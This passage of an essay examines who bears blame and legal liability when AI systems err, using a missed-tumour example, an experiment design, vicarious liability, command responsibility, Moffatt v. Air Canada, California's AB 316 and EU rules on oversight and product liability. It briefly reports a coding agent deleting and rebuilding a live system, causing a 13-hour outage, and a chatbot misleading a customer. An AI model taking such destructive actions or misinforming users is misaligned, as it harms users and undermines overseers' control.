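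A direct test could use old scans with known outcomes. Participants would use the same system, which would put the same wrong marks on a few scans. The researchers would tell half of them that the system was an extension of their own judgement, and the other half that it was a junior member of a team they led. The researchers would separately vary how tightly the system was coupled to its user, to distinguish the effect of the description from the effect of the way people worked. In each half, some participants would see the system's marks from the start, and their corrections would affect later marks. The others would record their own reading before seeing any marks. The experiment would also need some people to read the scans alone and others to read them with a human colleague, because the answer depends so much on the comparison.

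Participants would report how much control they felt while they worked. Afterwards, they would rate their own responsibility and that of the system, the hospital and the maker on separate scales, so that blaming one would not automatically excuse another. Other people would watch recordings and give the same ratings, because feeling responsible is different from being blamed.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Researchers need about 15.7/*d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between them, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For the smallest difference that Nyilasy and colleagues found, 0.24, they would need about 270 people for each description. Few researchers could recruit 540 radiologists, so most would probably have to start with students and a simpler task.

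If people accept that a machine can be part of its user, they should blame the user more for the same error when they read that the system is an extension of her. If they think that tight coupling with the machine weakens her control, they should blame her less as the coupling gets tighter, however the system is described. Both effects could occur together. In that case, a company could shift blame onto its users by calling its product an extension of their minds, without giving them any more control over it.

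## How the law assigns liability

If the patient sues, the court will look for someone who broke a legal duty, or for a rule that makes someone pay even if they broke no duty. Courts have long applied such rules to teams of people, and legislators have recently added others for AI. Nearly all of these rules treat the person and the machine as separate, so they resemble the team model more than symbiosis. But they also treat the machine as something people make and use, which is closer to Köhler's view of machines as instruments than to Nyholm's idea of collaboration.

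Liability also depends on the aim of the case. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) explains that civil law mainly repairs harm, and negligence is often enough for liability. Criminal law punishes, so it requires stronger proof and, except for minor offences, usually a guilty state of mind. A rule for compensating the patient may therefore be unsuitable for convicting anyone.

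### Employers and employees

An employer normally has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of her work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If the radiologist is an employee and read the scan carelessly, the patient can claim against the hospital, which can usually pay more than the radiologist can.

The rule does not apply to the software, because it requires a wrong by an employee. The law imposes no duty of care on a machine, so a machine cannot be negligent. Suppose again that the hospital has replaced its second radiologist with the AI system. The hospital was liable when the radiologist carelessly missed a tumour, however well it had chosen and trained her. If the system misses a tumour, the patient has to show that a person was at fault or that the product was defective. Replacing an employee with a machine may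 therefore reduce the hospital's liability for the same error.

It also gives the patient's lawyer a reason to focus on the remaining radiologist. Proving that she was careless is probably easier than proving that the hospital's schedule was unreasonable, and the hospital pays in either case. The hospital is the right party to pay, but the court ends up judging the radiologist's conduct instead of the schedule.

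In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission suggested as a remedy that an organisation using a machine in place of a human helper should be liable for the machine's failures as it would be for the helper's. Courts would at first judge the machine's performance against a human helper's, and later against that of other available machines, once these outperform people. This comes close to the team model but does not treat the machine as capable of wrongdoing. EU legislators have not adopted the proposal.

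### Commanders and troops

A military commander looks even more like Nyholm's leader, since he sets the goal, supervises and can intervene. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, he is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if the crimes result from his failure to control those forces properly. This applies only if he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes. He must also have failed to do everything necessary and reasonable in his power to prevent or stop the crimes or to report them for investigation. Civilian superiors are harder to convict, because the prosecution must prove that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

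Command responsibility under Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and the International Criminal Court can try only human beings. Most crimes in the statute also require intent and knowledge. In one of Walker-Munro and Assaad's hypothetical cases, a pilot attacks a convoy carrying refugees because sensor drones have classified the vehicles as military. The drones have committed no crime, and human scouts who honestly made the same mistake probably would not have committed one either, in which case Article 28 would not make their commander liable.

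The doctrine fails when an autonomous weapon kills civilians because of how its makers trained it. If soldiers deliberately kill civilians, the Court could convict a commander who should have seen it coming. With the weapon, no subordinate has committed a crime, so prosecutors would normally have to prove that the commander himself acted with intent and knowledge, and carelessness would rarely be enough. A commander of machines may therefore have less liability under Article 28 than a commander of people, even though he may bear more moral responsibility.

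The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each target. Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Like meaningful human control, the directive allows the human contribution to come well before the strike. But because it is an internal policy, it gives people injured by a weapon no right to compensation.

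### A duty for everyone in the chain

Walker-Munro and Assaad, looking for rules that better suit a human-machine team, argue that liability should depend on how the person and the machine interacted. They take three tests of blame from earlier work: whether the person knew the relevant facts, whether she had a suitable alternative, and whether she was free to choose it. Communication in both directions can affect all three. A machine may present a situation so that only one option looks reasonable, and it is then unclear whether the person who takes that option has made a decision.

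A person can also wrongly overrule the machine. In another of their cases, a destroyer's automated defences correctly assess an approaching allied aircraft as harmless, but the captain believes it is preparing to attack and shoots it down. A rule that simply favoured human judgement would protect the wrong decision here.

Walker-Munro and Assaad take their solution from Australian road freight law, which imposes a "chain of responsibility". Everyone involved in a shipment has a duty to make their part of it as safe as is reasonably practicable. After an accident, investigators examine the whole chain for breaches, and one party's breach does not excuse another's. Walker-Munro and Assaad would apply this to military teams from design to deployment. Designers, for example, would have to take legal advice and ask whether a function is suitable for automation. The armed forces would have to run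 their own tests instead of relying on the manufacturer's, and operators could not use a system until someone had judged them competent.

This would work well for the missed tumour, because the maker, the hospital and the radiologist would each have a duty that matched what they could do. But Walker-Munro and Assaad claim too much when they write that the chain makes it irrelevant who made the decision, because they still expect the pilot to bear some liability for attacking without checking the target by eye. Whether that is fair depends on whether he could have checked, so deciding what was reasonably practicable still means asking what he knew and what he could control.

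The proposal has other limits, some of which Walker-Munro and Assaad acknowledge. Trade secrets or military secrecy may hide how a system works, and judges may not understand the code even if they see it. A manufacturer could also argue that no reasonable test available at the time would have found the defect.

### The defence that the machine acted for itself

A company might try to escape liability by treating its machine as a separate agent. The Civil Resolution Tribunal considered an argument of this kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue.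 The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel.

Moffatt booked flights both ways at full price and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the conversation, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still refused to pay, and Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

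Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and said it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The words "separate legal entity" were Rivers's interpretation of the airline's position, though others have since attributed them to the airline. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, since employers are normally liable for what employees wrongly tell customers at work.

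Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that this caused him a loss. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything there, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another.

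He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, C$812.02 in all. (Two slips of ten dollars in his arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt money. On the prices and taxes he lists, the damages come to C$670.88.)

The reasoning follows the instrument view. Rivers did not need to decide how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada had told him nothing about it. The lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on the liability of people who use pre-programmed automated tools. As Business Law Today notes, the decision did not come from a court, so it is better evidence of how an adjudicator is likely to react than of settled law.

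The missed tumour case would be harder to decide than Moffatt's. Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that Moffatt could win because the harm was discrete, the cause was simple and a suitable tribunal existed. The chatbot also addressed the customer directly, whereas the radiologist stood between the software and the patient. The hospital could therefore accept responsibility for its software and still dispute whether the software or the radiologist's own reading caused the harm.

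The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The rule covers makers, deployers and individual users.

The Californian statute creates no new liability. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The maker of Matthias's adaptive lift could not argue in a Californian court that the lift acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the lift would learn, so the statute does not narrow the responsibility gap.

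The Californian rule may also encourage companies to blame people instead of the AI. Medsker and Virmani describe an incident in December 2025 in which Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, was supposed to fix a defect in a cloud service but deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. A company could still make that argument under the rule, and a software maker could still blame the radiologist. The argument is sometimes correct, so a court should compare the user's mistake with the company's decision to build or deploy a system that could do so much damage before anyone could step in.

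### The European duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on the provider, usually the maker, and the deployer. In the European Commission's current text, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

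Article 26 of the European Commission's text requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

Together the two articles describe a human leader with competence, information and authority. Neither mentions time, though a court could read it into "support". A hospital might therefore comply and still leave its radiologist too little time to check the marks. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

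*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises how the Act divides duties. Automation bias depends on the setting as well as the software, and the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design or context as causes. The paper also doubts that authorities can enforce a duty to enable awareness of the bias. Even if they could, the trial of trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

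Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose and for at least six months. A missed tumour may be discovered later than that, and a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could lose the best evidence of what the system had marked. A court might decide, however, that six months was too short for a system with this purpose.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply to listed uses, such as employment and credit assessment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, those products include medical devices. The date for the radiologist's software may still change, because a December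 2025 European Commission proposal on medical devices would also amend the Act's list of such products.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. For software updated monthly, the exemption will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities instead have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030. The same regulation also weakened a duty already in force. Employers must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

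The Act's main sanctions are fines, which do not compensate a patient. She could still use a breach of the Act as evidence that the hospital or the maker had been careless.

### Defective software

Compensation depends on other rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems. A manufacturer is liable for injury from a defective product even if it took every precaution. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

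Two of the directive's provisions address machines that change after sale. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer generally cannot escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale if it came from an update under the manufacturer's control. If the last monthly update made the radiologist's software unsafe, the manufacturer would be liable even if it had tested the update carefully.

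Third, the maker's liability to the patient does not shrink because somebody else, such as the radiologist who leads the team, also contributed to the harm. The maker may recover part of the compensation from the radiologist or the hospital, but the patient does not have to wait for them to settle their shares.

One missed tumour does not prove a defect, however, because nobody is entitled to expect software that never misses one. The patient would have to show that this system was less safe than it should have been. Under the directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the software was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time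 could not have revealed the defect, unless national law excludes that defence. The hospital is liable under the directive only if it takes on a role like the manufacturer's, for example by substantially modifying the software.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue anyone who was at fault in using AI. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so claims against hospitals and doctors still depend on each country's own law of fault.

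The withdrawn proposal would probably not have helped in the radiologist's case. Its recitals excluded claims where an AI system only gave advice and a person then decided, on the ground that a court could trace the damage to that person. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the machine's advice still influences the person's decision, contrary to what this exclusion assumes.

### When the device is part of the person

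Very little law treats a user and a device as one. Even when a device is implanted in the body, the law treats its maker as a separate party. In *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice considered pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from batches with a potential defect. It held that such a device could count as defective without proof that the individual device had failed, and that the maker's liability could cover the operation to replace it. The patients' very close dependence on these devices strengthened their claim against the manufacturer.

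Liability would be harder to assign with brain-computer interfaces, which let a person control a machine through brain signals. Walker-Munro and Assaad mention a US military project to develop them for able-bodied service members, with drones and cyber defence among the possible uses. They only briefly discuss the case where person and machine are "inextricably combined". They think it may then be impossible to separate out the human as someone who chose freely, and they ask what remedy could apply to a person who had no conscious control over what happened.

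That would reduce the user's liability, whereas treating a device as part of its user seemed to make her responsible for all its mistakes. A court would also have trouble with causation. To decide whether a defective mark led the radiologist to miss the tumour, it would have to ask what she would have seen without the mark. The more her reading habits and the software have adapted to each other, the less anyone, including her, can say about that.

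### Whom each rule reaches

In the table, the user is the person who works with the machine.

| Rule | User | Deployer | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | Must have been at fault herself | Pays for her fault even if it has none | Pays for its own employees' faults |
| Rome Statute, Article 28 | Only if she is a superior | Commanders and other superiors, if a subordinate committed a crime | No |
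| Directive 3000.09 | Must use appropriate care | Commanders must use appropriate care | Indirectly, through design requirements |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Not at issue | Liable for its chatbot's misleading advice | Not at issue |
| California's AB 316 | Cannot plead that the AI acted autonomously | The same | The same |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (not yet applicable) | No duty, unless she is also the deployer | Must choose and support the overseer and monitor the system | Must make oversight possible |
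| New EU Product Liability Directive | No | Only if it takes on something like the maker's role | Liable for a defect without fault |

A radiologist who runs her own practice would be both user and deployer, so the AI Act's duties would fall on her. An employed radiologist has no duty under Articles 14 and 26, although the oversight system relies on her. Ordinary negligence law still applies to her. The better her employer has documented her training and her authority to overrule the software, the harder it will be for her to explain why she did not use that authority. Medsker and Virmani warn that companies use a required human check as a shield in this way. To counter this defence, her lawyer would need records of how many scans she had to read that day and what the hospital knew about the software's last update.

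None of the rules in the table would make anyone compensate the patient for the delay in her treatment if the software met the expected standard of safety, the hospital organised the work sensibly and the radiologist read the scan with proper care.
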